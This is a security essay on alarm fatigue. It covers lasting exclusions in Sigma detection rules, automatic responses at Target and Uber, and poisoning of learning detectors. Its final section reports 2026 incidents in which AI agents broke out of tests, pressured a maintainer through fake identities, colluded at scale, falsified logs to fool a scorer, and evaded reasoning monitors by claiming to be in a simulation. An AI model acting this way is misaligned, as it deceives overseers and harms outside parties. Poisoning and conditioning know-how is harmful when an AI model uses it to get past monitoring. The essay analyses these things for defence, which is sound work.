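Maintainers rarely remove an exclusion from a detection rule once they have added it. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, by Sudaroli Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, covers nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions more than five times as often as they removed them, and about 87% of exclusions remained after three years. This persistence would help an attacker who uses target conditioning, because the administrator's filter has to stay in place until the real attack. But the researchers examined only the rules and their history, so they can't tell whether an attacker prompted any of the exclusions.

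### How an exclusion gets into a rule

A detection rule is a pattern that software compares with every new entry in an organisation's logs, such as a program starting or a user signing in. If an entry matches, the rule raises an alarm. Here is a simplified Sigma rule that watches for tampering with the scheduled tasks that protect a Windows computer:

```
selection:   someone deleted or disabled a scheduled task
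             AND the task belongs to System Restore, Defender or BitLocker
filter:      the computer's own account did it
alert when:  selection AND NOT filter
```

The original rule had no filter, and it kept going off when Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, removed its own tasks and added them back during upgrades. In December 2022 a maintainer added the filter, with a comment explaining why. The rule still looks for the same tasks, but it ignores anything the computer's own account does to them. An intruder who can act as that account can delete the tasks without setting off this rule.

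Maintainers can also add an item to an existing filter, and about 31% of the added exclusions in the study were of this kind. For example, another Sigma rule raises an alarm when a program accesses the memory of the Windows process that handles passwords. In November 2021 a maintainer changed one line of that rule to add a program to its list of harmless ones. Such exclusions are easy to miss because they lengthen a list without changing the rule's structure.

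### Nine years of additions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied the 2,355 Sigma rules whose detection logic had changed at least once, a total of 8,234 revisions up to April 2026. Their program counted a revision as an added exclusion if the rule excluded more than before and its selection had gained no new conditions. The second test is necessary because maintainers sometimes extend a rule to a new kind of event and add a filter to make the new part usable, so the rule covers more than it did before despite the added filter.

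Dhananjeyan then labelled 120 revisions by hand, without seeing the maintainers' explanations, and could not decide on 27 of them. The program had flagged 58 of the rest as added exclusions, and Dhananjeyan agreed with 48 (83%). The researchers also estimate that the program found about 91% of all added exclusions, but this figure is less certain because it depends on only 35 revisions, 13 of which represent a group of 5,861. Dhananjeyan found no missed exclusions among those 13, but with such a small sample, the miss rate in the group could still be 20%.

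The explanations for these changes are more reassuring. Maintainers used words such as "false positive" or "noisy" in 31% of their messages for revisions that added exclusions, compared with 3% for revisions that neither added nor removed one.

The program found 1,642 added exclusions and 304 withdrawals, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The imbalance is spread across many rules, not just a few noisy ones. Maintainers changed the exclusions of 559 rules, of which 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with and only 37 ended up with fewer.

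The hand check didn't test whether the 304 withdrawals were real, and some were not. One rule watches for programs that load a Windows component used in backups, which ransomware also loads before it encrypts files. The rule gained 27 exclusions and appeared to lose three, but the maintainer had only rewritten those three in a slightly different form. In another rule, a maintainer replaced two named programs with a pattern that covered a whole directory. The counting program recorded this as a withdrawal, although the rule now ignored more activity.

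The researchers estimate that 96.6% of exclusions last at least a month, 89.9% at least a year and 86.7% at least three years, so an exclusion that survives its first year has about a 96% chance of surviving the next two. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because averaging only the exclusions that maintainers had removed would have left out the long-lived ones.

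The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower than 86.7%, though the researchers regard it as a minimum. Their program counts an exclusion as removed once the rule's total number of exclusions falls back to its earlier level, even if the maintainer withdrew a different one. It can also miss removals. If one revision adds three exclusions and a later one withdraws two, the total stays above its old level and the program records no removal.

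### Why exclusions stay

Exclusions on rules with no backup were about as likely to remain in force as those on other rules. The Sigma rules in the study cover 329 attack techniques from a standard catalogue called ATT&CK, and 84 of those techniques have only one rule. On such rules, 63 of 71 exclusions were still in force (89%), compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on other rules (86%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.49). If maintainers reviewed exclusions according to the harm they could do, they would presumably start with the rules that have no backup.

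Dhananjeyan and Kumaran conclude that nothing in the process takes account of consequences, but eight removals are weak evidence for this because they are too few to reveal a moderate difference. The researchers also judged each rule's backup by the collection as it stood in 2026, which may have looked different to a maintainer in 2021. Still, they found no sign that maintainers take special care with these rules.

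Their explanation is that exclusions last because each one silences the alarm that would have prompted someone to review it. After a maintainer adds an exclusion, the rule still raises alarms about everything else and seems to be working, but the excluded activity never reaches anyone's queue. If an intruder used the computer's own account to delete the Defender tasks, the rule would not raise an alarm, so nobody would have a reason to reread its filter.

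The timing fits this explanation. About half of all removals happened within six months and three-quarters within a year, when somebody might still remember making the change. But the researchers did not test the idea, and the same pattern would appear if most exclusions were correct. For example, Defender still upgrades itself, so the filter for it is still useful. Removing an exclusion is also more work than adding one, since someone has to find out what it was for and whether the software it covers is still in use. These explanations could all be true.

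*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) gives some support to the idea that loosened rules are rarely tightened. It analysed 130,000 network detection rules at a company that monitors hundreds of clients, and found that most had never been modified. Staff said they updated rules when they had nothing else to do, or when a rule raised too many alarms. An exclusion reduces the alarms a rule raises, so staff are less likely to update it for that second reason.

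*Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 professionals who manage detection rules. They judged a rule mostly by how many alarms and false positives it produced, and had almost no way to learn of attacks it had missed. By these measures, an exclusion that reduces alarms improves a rule even if it also hides an attack.

Defenders sometimes review loosened rules without an alarm to prompt them. For years Microsoft advised administrators to exclude certain folders and programs from antivirus scanning on Exchange, its email server. In *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (February 2023), it told them to remove four of these exclusions because they could hide the malicious code that attackers most often plant on such servers. Microsoft had checked that its own antivirus program could scan the files without slowing down or destabilising the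 current version of Exchange. This review followed a change in the threat, but an expiry date on each exclusion would prompt a review without waiting for one.

### Rules that change back and forth

Other research on the same collection seems to suggest the opposite. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) compared Sigma with a collection published by the software company Splunk, covering 6,859 rules in total. They used GPT-5, a language model, to infer the purpose of each revision. Among rules whose logic had changed, 29.8% in Sigma and 26.2% in Splunk's collection had switched between revisions meant to catch more attacks and revisions meant to cut false alarms. In Sigma, 344 rules had changed direction at least twice, and 58% of those were still switching when the study ended.

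A rule can switch like this and still keep all its exclusions, because maintainers can make it catch more by adding something new to look for. For example, maintainers of a Sigma rule that looks for system tools renamed by an attacker repeatedly added a tool to the list and, in the same revision, excluded that tool when it ran under its usual name.

Long and Evans also report that maintainers restored the previous structure in the very next revision for only 9% of the Sigma rules whose logic had changed. They typically did so in under five days, but that figure leaves out every change that nobody undid.

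The timing of rule changes fits the idea that alarms prompt much of the work. The median gap between two consecutive false-alarm fixes to a Sigma rule was 32 days, compared with 125 days between two consecutive changes that widened a rule. False alarms probably get quick attention because someone has to deal with them, while a missing detection goes unnoticed until someone thinks of it.

### Which exclusions could an attacker use?

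An exclusion is only useful to an attacker who can meet its conditions. An attacker can evade a rule that ignores any program called `chrome.exe` by giving their own program that name. If the exclusion applies only in a protected folder, the attacker also needs permission to write there, which ordinary users don't have.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran sorted 5,336 file paths and filenames from the exclusions in this way. An unprivileged program could match 64.1% of them by choosing its filename or, in a few cases, by running from a folder that any user can write to. They also separated entries that name a single file from those that cover a whole folder or a broad pattern, and used both distinctions to decide which entries to review first.

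| What the attacker needs | Names one file | Covers a folder or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No special privilege | 50.5% | 12.3% (review first) |
| Privileged access | 18.4% (leave alone) | 13.3% |

The other 5.5% fall outside these four groups. This order lets a reviewer start with 657 entries instead of 5,336. The order doesn't show which exclusions are mistakes, because a broad exclusion may be right for a company that runs the software everywhere.

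The 64.1% figure probably overstates how many complete exclusions an unprivileged program could meet, because the researchers judged each entry separately and some filters combine several conditions. For example, a filter might require both a certain filename and a location inside the Windows folder, so the name alone would not be enough.

Broad exclusions can also leave a large gap, even when they cover only privileged folders. In October 2022 the rule about the backup component gained exclusions for both Program Files folders, where Windows keeps most installed software. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace the folders with the exact applications they need. The exclusions were still there in 2026, and any organisation that installs the rule without reading the comment gets them in full. An intruder with administrator rights could run any program from those folders without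 setting off this rule.

Maintainers do sometimes fix such problems unasked. One replaced five bare filenames, including `chrome.exe`, with three full paths.

Attackers may not need an exclusion to evade a rule. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, tested 292 Sigma rules that watch for suspicious programs starting on Windows. They could evade 110 completely and 19 partly by rewording a command without changing what it did, for example by using the long form of an option instead of the short one. A detector they trained to spot near matches to the rules caught 70% of these evasions and raised no false alarms.

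*The Exclusion Ratchet* cites these results as evasions in a live enterprise network, but Uetz and colleagues created the evasions in a test environment and used only records of harmless activity from the enterprise. The evasions show that public rules have gaps, but they reveal little about the gaps that maintainers create on purpose, because none relied on an exclusion. The researchers also found no reliable figures on how often real attackers evade rules this way.

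### What a lasting exclusion is worth to an attacker

Attackers use exclusions that already exist. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2024), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, reports that the hacking group Turla put installation files for its malware in folders that the victim's security software did not scan. The entry doesn't suggest that Turla caused those exclusions.

An attacker who did cause an exclusion by triggering a few alarms could leave the network alone for a year and then return, if the exclusion lasts as long as those in Sigma usually do. By then few people would connect the alarms with the intrusion, and the records might be gone.

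But triggering alarms is a slow and risky way to get an exclusion when public rules already contain thousands. An attacker can read those rules without touching the victim's network, and reword a command if no exclusion fits. The tactic makes more sense against private rules, which the attacker can't read, but then the attacker also can't see whether the administrator has added the exclusion. Testing for it could set off another alarm, this time with no harmless explanation ready.

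Sigma itself would be hard to manipulate this way, because its maintainers hear from many organisations and publish every change. But a false report that persuaded them would loosen the rule for everyone who installs the next version. The maintainers' messages can't show whether this has happened, because they record that someone believed an alarm was false, and a successful attack would leave the same record.

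It is also unclear how well the 86.7% figure applies to a company's own exclusions. Its staff know when they retire a piece of software, so they might remove the matching exclusion sooner than Sigma's maintainers would, but they might also forget it for longer because no outsider will read it. The company that Vermeer and colleagues studied didn't edit the rules it bought and filtered out unwanted alarms by other means, so those exclusions would not appear in the rules' history. A researcher would also need the history of the filters, which few companies will share because it shows what their detectors ignore.

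## What changes when the response is automatic?

An automatic response takes action every time it fires, such as cutting off a laptop or braking a car. The response isn't subject to alarm fatigue, but the people it interrupts have good reason to want it loosened. Some detectors also loosen automatically as they relearn from recent data what counts as normal, so an attacker who can influence that data may not have to persuade anyone to change the settings.

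### From reporting to acting

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, noted that most commercial network detectors could take countermeasures as well as report attacks, such as closing a connection or changing a router's filters. They warned that an attacker could trick these detectors into acting against legitimate users, often without anyone noticing the trick.

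A false alarm from a system that only reports mostly wastes its operators' time, but one from a system that acts automatically also disrupts other people, such as a salesperson whose laptop loses its connection during a call. These people never see the alarm and can't judge whether it was justified, so they complain to a manager, who may know little more. This kind of pressure led Microsoft to raise its recommended lockout threshold. In the cost-loss rule, C is larger when the response is automatic, and most of it falls on people outside the security team.

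An automatic response may also give the attacker better information. The thief in Athens had to guess which sensors the guard had switched off, and he guessed wrong. When the response is an automatic block, the attacker can see at once whether the connection drops. If connections that used to drop start staying open, the defenders have probably loosened the response, although they might instead be watching quietly.

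### Target, 2013

In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment-card records and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is the main official account. Committee staff relied on press reports and outside experts because Target had not finished its own investigation.

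Target had a malware detector from the security company FireEye. On 30 November the attackers installed malware to move the stolen data out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. The detector reportedly raised an urgent alert each time. Target's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team didn't react to FireEye's alerts and hadn't allowed the detector to delete the malware automatically. The data began to leave on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert, and Target learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

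There is little evidence that alarm fatigue was to blame. The Senate Commerce Committee staff noted that the alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", and thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but they didn't say how often it did. Target said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up, which sounds more like the team misjudged the alert than failed to read it.

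The evidence about the automatic deletion is better. Bloomberg reported that Target's team had turned it off before the attack, citing two people who had audited the detector's performance. Two security experts then told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned the function off, because it sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. If the experts were right, Target turned it off for the same reason as most customers, to avoid interrupting its own staff.

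Turning off automatic deletion kept false alarms from disrupting the business, but it meant that stopping the theft after an alert depended entirely on the security team's judgement. That choice could have been sensible if somebody had acted on the alerts that remained.

The attackers benefited from a defence that was already in the state an alarm-fatigue attacker would try to create, but they did not want to set off alarms, and nothing suggests that they caused the loosening. Around the same time, intruders at Neiman Marcus, another American retailer, set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff reportedly dismissed as false positives. Those alarms also seem to have been a by-product of the theft.

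### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had built a one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", into the car's emergency braking. Uber told investigators it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

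| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44–45 mph | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system predicted a collision, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
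| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Two other faults had used up more than four seconds before the delay began. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system also used its maximum permitted braking only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. By a rough calculation, braking at that maximum immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little.

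The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected, but only if other safeguards could compensate for it. Uber had removed two such safeguards. One was the Volvo's own automatic braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. It was disabled because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, suggested that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

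About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber's cameras could have revealed such habits, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

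Braking for a false alarm can lead to a rear-end collision. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the investigators didn't say whether any of these followed a needless stop. Uber and Target both limited an automatic response to avoid the harm a false alarm could cause, and relied on people to act instead without making sure that they would.

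Nobody was setting off false alarms to make Uber loosen its braking. After the fatal crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, which it could have done before the crash.

### Detectors that loosen themselves

At Target and Uber, people decided to loosen the response. A detector can also loosen it automatically if it adjusts to recent activity, as many must because networks change.

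The simplest case is a threshold that adjusts automatically to keep the number of alarms steady, which false alarms can loosen even if no person reads them. Suppose a detector gives every event a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and each week it sets the next week's threshold so that the current week's events would have produced 1,000 alarms. In an ordinary week, that puts the threshold at 70. An attacker then sends 1,000 harmless events that score 90. The next threshold is at least 90, so a real attack that scores 80 passes without an alarm.

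An attacker can also avoid setting off alarms and slowly change what the detector treats as normal. Researchers call this poisoning because the attacker contaminates the data the detector learns from. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a gradual version that they named "boiling frog", after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water.

Their detector looked for sudden floods of traffic on Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. Every five minutes it measured the traffic on 54 links. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector found these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that picks out the directions in which data vary most. It then split each new measurement into two parts:

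measurement = part that fits the normal patterns + leftover

If the squared size of the leftover exceeded a threshold, the detector raised an alarm. It relearned the normal patterns every week from the previous week's traffic, after throwing out anything it had flagged. The attack exploits that weekly routine:

1. The attacker chooses the route that the later flood will take and adds a little extra traffic to it, which makes the route's traffic more variable.
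2. At the next retraining, PCA picks up this variation, and the normal patterns tilt towards the chosen route.
3. The attacker adds slightly more the following week. The detector now tolerates more variation on that route, so most of the extra traffic survives the filtering and tilts the patterns further.
4. The attacker launches the flood. Much of it fits the normal patterns, so the leftover may be too small to raise an alarm.

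For a flood of size *d* at an angle *θ* to the normal patterns, the leftover is *d* × sin *θ*. If poisoning reduces the angle from 90° to 30°, the leftover halves and its square falls to a quarter, so a flood has to be twice as large to set off the same alarm.

Rubinstein and colleagues increased the average traffic on the affected links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After three weeks of 5% growth it missed 50%, and after three weeks of 15% growth it missed more than 70%. An attacker with only one week had to increase traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss 50% of floods. The slow attack eventually needed nearly as much extra traffic, but no single week looked unusual. At the three lower growth rates, the detector's filtering removed only about 5% of the added traffic.

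The German jamming of British radar in 1942 followed the same logic, with operators in the place of the weekly retraining.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The one-week tests used real traffic from Abilene, but the tests over several weeks used simulated traffic, because the real traffic changed so much that the detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. The attacker had to control a point where traffic entered the network, and the results apply to one kind of detector. Making the detector learn more patterns didn't help, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. A version that used statistics less sensitive to extreme values did much better and roughly halved the attacker's success in the one-week tests.

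Poisoning can also make a detector raise many false alarms. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) distinguishes this kind of attack from poisoning that hides a later intrusion. Some of Rubinstein's co-authors had earlier tried the false-alarm kind on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from its user's messages. When an idealised set of attack emails made up 1% of the training mail, the filter classified 83% of legitimate messages as spam and was unsure about another 12%. Few people would keep using such a filter. This is the attrition route, with the detector itself producing the false alarms after the attacker has stopped.

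### How well do current detectors resist poisoning?

The answer depends on the detector and on what the attacker can add to its training data. *Can't Boil This Frog* reported fairly reassuring results for a neural network that kept retraining on data from an experimental water-treatment plant. The network still detected all ten relevant attacks after the researchers tried to poison its training data.

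In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on data from the same type of plant. They contaminated the training data by 1% to 10% of its original size, either by adding records of real attacks labelled as normal or by adding random noise to normal records. The mislabelled attacks did more damage, especially to detectors that judge a measurement by its distance from its neighbours. A detector's score on clean data did not predict how well it performed when trained on contaminated data, so a buyer who compares only detection rates could easily pick a fragile one.

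PCA was among the more stable detectors in that comparison, although Rubinstein's team had earlier poisoned it with modest amounts of traffic. The results probably differ because Ozbek and colleagues inserted attack records without tailoring them to any detector, while Rubinstein's team designed its traffic to exploit PCA's sensitivity to variation. A detector that survives accidental contamination may therefore still fail against someone who knows how it works. The comparison also used a single round of training, with thresholds set on clean data, so it didn't test slow poisoning over many rounds.

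Much smaller amounts of altered training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a detector misjudge any traffic containing it. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) did this by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. The detector performed almost normally on all other traffic, so ordinary accuracy tests and counts of false alarms would be unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. But the attacker first has to get suitable records into the training data, which may be harder than setting off an alarm.

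Defenders commonly guard against manipulation by watching for drift, a change in the data or in the detector's performance. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, part of the documentation for an intrusion detection tool, advises users to freeze updates when the drift looks abnormal and to have an analyst approve any large change in what counts as normal. It gives boiling-frog attacks as one reason.

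Drift alarms may miss the poisoning, however. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned detectors for networks of household and industrial devices while the detectors were learning. None of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned example when the attacker mislabeled training examples, and a few did when the attacker added noise instead (1 of 24 in one test). This measure is strict, since a slightly later alarm could still have been useful, but the results give little support to the idea that drift monitoring alone will stop a slow attack.

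Attackers can also target the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out that drift detectors for malware have a different purpose and design from the classifiers they protect, so knowing how to attack one isn't enough to predict how the two will behave together. If drift alarms freeze updates, an attacker who can trigger them at will could keep an old model in service until ordinary changes in the network make it raise more and more false alarms. The analyst who approves large changes may never see a slow attack, because each week's change is small.

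It is unclear how many organisations are exposed to this. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of how to check a retrained detector before putting it into service, describes systems that retrain and install their own updates, but it also notes that learning detectors have long been studied but rarely used in practice. A network that relies on fixed rules can't be poisoned in this way, although its staff can still be persuaded to add an exclusion.

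### Automatic containment and AI triage

Commercial products now offer automatic containment, which isolates machines or accounts during an attack, and AI triage, which sorts alarms before a person sees them. Microsoft's Defender products include both.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a feature called automatic attack disruption combines signals from email, user accounts and computers. When these signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way, the feature can disable a user's account or stop other computers from communicating with an infected one, without waiting for approval. Staff can reverse these actions. Organisations can also choose, for each group of machines, whether the software removes ordinary malware by itself or waits for a person to approve, the same choice Target faced.

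Requiring several signals makes it harder for an attacker to induce an alarm, since a few wrong passwords are not enough. But administrators can also exclude chosen accounts and machines from the automatic response. They will probably be most tempted to exclude senior staff's accounts and essential servers, where an interruption does the most harm and where an intruder would most like to be. These exclusions are easier to review than those buried in detection rules, because they name the organisation's own assets.

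Automatic blocking is easiest to justify when a mistake would do little harm. The American supercomputing centre's router, for example, blocks only outside addresses. Isolating one of the centre's own machines could interrupt a researcher's work. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROVX, a program designed to help with these harder decisions. Given an alarm about a chain of events on a computer, such as a browser extension starting an unknown program, PROVX looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would change the detector's verdict. Those links are candidates for blocking.

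In tests on recorded attacks, removing the chosen links changed the detector's verdict for about 46% of alarms on average. Wu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that blocking those links on a real computer would be safe or would stop the attack. They recommend giving the list to an analyst and advise against using it to block links automatically. But anything that waits for an analyst joins a queue, since they estimate that a ten-person team can handle about 300 of the thousands of alarms a typical company receives each day.

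AI triage is meant to shorten the queue. Microsoft's phishing triage agent uses a language model to decide whether emails that employees have reported as suspicious are real threats, and it can close the reports it judges to be false alarms. Analysts can correct its decisions in ordinary language, and the agent can apply those corrections to later cases.

This feedback is useful because analysts have knowledge of their company that a general model lacks, such as which odd-looking newsletter is genuine. But it also creates another opportunity for target conditioning. If an analyst investigates an induced alarm, finds nothing and tells the agent that such messages are harmless, the analyst has in effect written an exclusion. The agent may then apply it thousands of times, on every shift. A correction in ordinary language may also be vaguer than a filter in a detection rule, which would make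 its scope harder to determine.

A company considering such a tool should therefore find out whether past dismissals influence later decisions, and whether anyone can list and withdraw them. A triage system that assesses each alarm without using past dismissals will repeat some mistakes, but an attacker can't use repeated false alarms to train it to dismiss real ones.

### Which routes remain open?

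Automation mostly protects against overload. It does less about conditioning, and it can make attrition worse.

| Design | Overload | Conditioning | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block under a fixed rule | Closed, unless a flood exceeds the machine's capacity | Open only through the people who set thresholds and exclusions | Open, since every false alarm interrupts somebody |
| Automatic response that waits for a person | Open | Open | Smaller, since a person can prevent needless interruptions |
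| Detector that retrains on recent data | Mostly closed | Open, even if no person is involved | Smaller at first, but poisoning can cause more false alarms |
| AI triage that reuses analysts' corrections | Mostly closed | Open through the corrections | Smaller for analysts, unchanged for people whom a response interrupts |

The fixed rule looks safest in this table, and it may well be safest against a patient attacker, but somebody can always change it. Analysts in a SOC can leave a blocking rule unchanged through 50 false alarms with no effort, but the head of sales may not put up with losing the order system 50 times.

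Combining designs can also reopen a route of attack that one of them had closed. If an AI triage system passes its verdicts to an automatic response, no tired analyst has to act on the alarm. But one mistaken correction can then stop the response from firing, and the people it used to interrupt will have no reason to complain.

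## Could a patient AI attacker wear down pre-delegated defences?

AI could make alarm-fatigue attacks practical against many organisations at once, because a program can set off the same alarm every night with little human effort. It would help attackers most when the defender's automatic responses are disruptive, because better AI can help the defender sort alarms faster, but the defender still suffers the disruption each time a response fires. However, the tactic also takes restraint, and the AI systems that broke into real computers in 2026 were much more persistent than restrained.

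The attacker could be a criminal using AI tools, or an AI agent (a program that works through a task by itself) that nobody told to attack. The criminal can wait for as long as the tools stay cheap. An agent acting without permission may also have to hide from its operators, who might replace it at any time.

### What AI attackers did in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software built for security testing with cheap open models. According to the agency, these tools work faster and search more thoroughly than unaided people, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. They exploit only familiar weaknesses and are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily,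 but the agency warned that later tools may be stealthier.

A noisy attacker can overload a SOC without meaning to, as internet scanners did at the American supercomputing centre. Causing alarm fatigue deliberately takes more care, especially if the alarms have to look false, and many of the early AI-assisted attacks were careless. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes exposed servers, poorly hidden activity and prompts left behind in malware. In one ransomware attack, an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on, but the bitcoin address for the ransom may have been a hallucination.

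The AI company Anthropic published an assessment in September of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Before that, it had looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

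Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued their assigned tasks. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond those tasks. Mythos 5 was persistent, but it published three versions of a malicious package on a public site, which was likely to attract attention.

A separate incident that summer did involve deception. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking test with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5.

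In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer, who refused to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

This is the closest of the 2026 incidents to an alarm-fatigue attack, because the agent repeatedly pressed a human reviewer and disguised what it was doing. But it was seeking approval for its code, and the one alarm it is known to have set off was an accident. AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers after the agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

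In the largest incident, during a July hacking test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

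| | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's test | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | 10 to 34 hours a run | 25 to 28 July | 8 to 13 July, including the planning |
| Concealment | None found | Agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless | Agents falsified small parts of their own logs to fool the scorer |
| Cooperation between agents | None found | Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left | About 1,200 agents shared a message board |

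None of these accounts describes an AI setting off alarms to get defenders to loosen a response, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, cautions that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

### What AI changes for each side

AI helps both sides in overload attacks. An attacker can produce alarms in bulk, as Stick did in 2001, and can now make each one different, so they are harder to merge or discard. The defender can have a model read alarms faster than any team could. While investigating its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to review them.

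That search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier AI search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four, so a system that never gets tired can still overlook something. Defenders also have to pay for the computing, so an attacker can drain their budget instead of overloading them. If checking an alarm costs 10 cents, an attacker who triggers a million alarms costs the defender $100,000.

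People still have to examine the alarms the AI can't resolve. If it passes on only 1% of 100,000 alarms a day, they have 1,000 to examine, more than three times what Wu and colleagues estimate a ten-person team can handle. A clever attacker would therefore try to make alarms just suspicious enough to reach a person.

An AI attacker's main advantage in conditioning defenders is that it can tailor the false alarms to each target. The thief in Athens spent months learning the habits of one gallery's guards, and few burglars could do that for 50 galleries at once. An AI might learn details about 50 companies, such as which backup software they use and when it runs, and imitate a different harmless fault at each. The agent in AISI's test did a small version of this when it researched the project's maintainers and invented people to approach them.

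Defenders gain records that cover many sites. Suppose one security company watches 50 customers, and each has a 1% chance of a certain odd fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least five customers have it in the same month is only about 1 in 7,000. The security company would therefore see a pattern in faults that looked ordinary to each customer.

A faulty software update could produce the same pattern, so the security company would still have to investigate. An attacker who imitated a different fault at each customer might produce no pattern. Sharing memory also spreads mistakes, because a wrong dismissal at one customer could become an exclusion at all 50, much like the analyst's corrections to an AI triage system.

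AI triage can also accept innocent explanations too readily. Anthropic tested several new monitors on its incidents and found that the ones designed to review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Monitors built to block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. An induced alarm also comes with a harmless explanation, so a triage system needs to check that explanation against evidence the attacker can't write.

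AI helps defenders least against attrition, because an interruption is just as disruptive whether an analyst or a model approved the alarm. The NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

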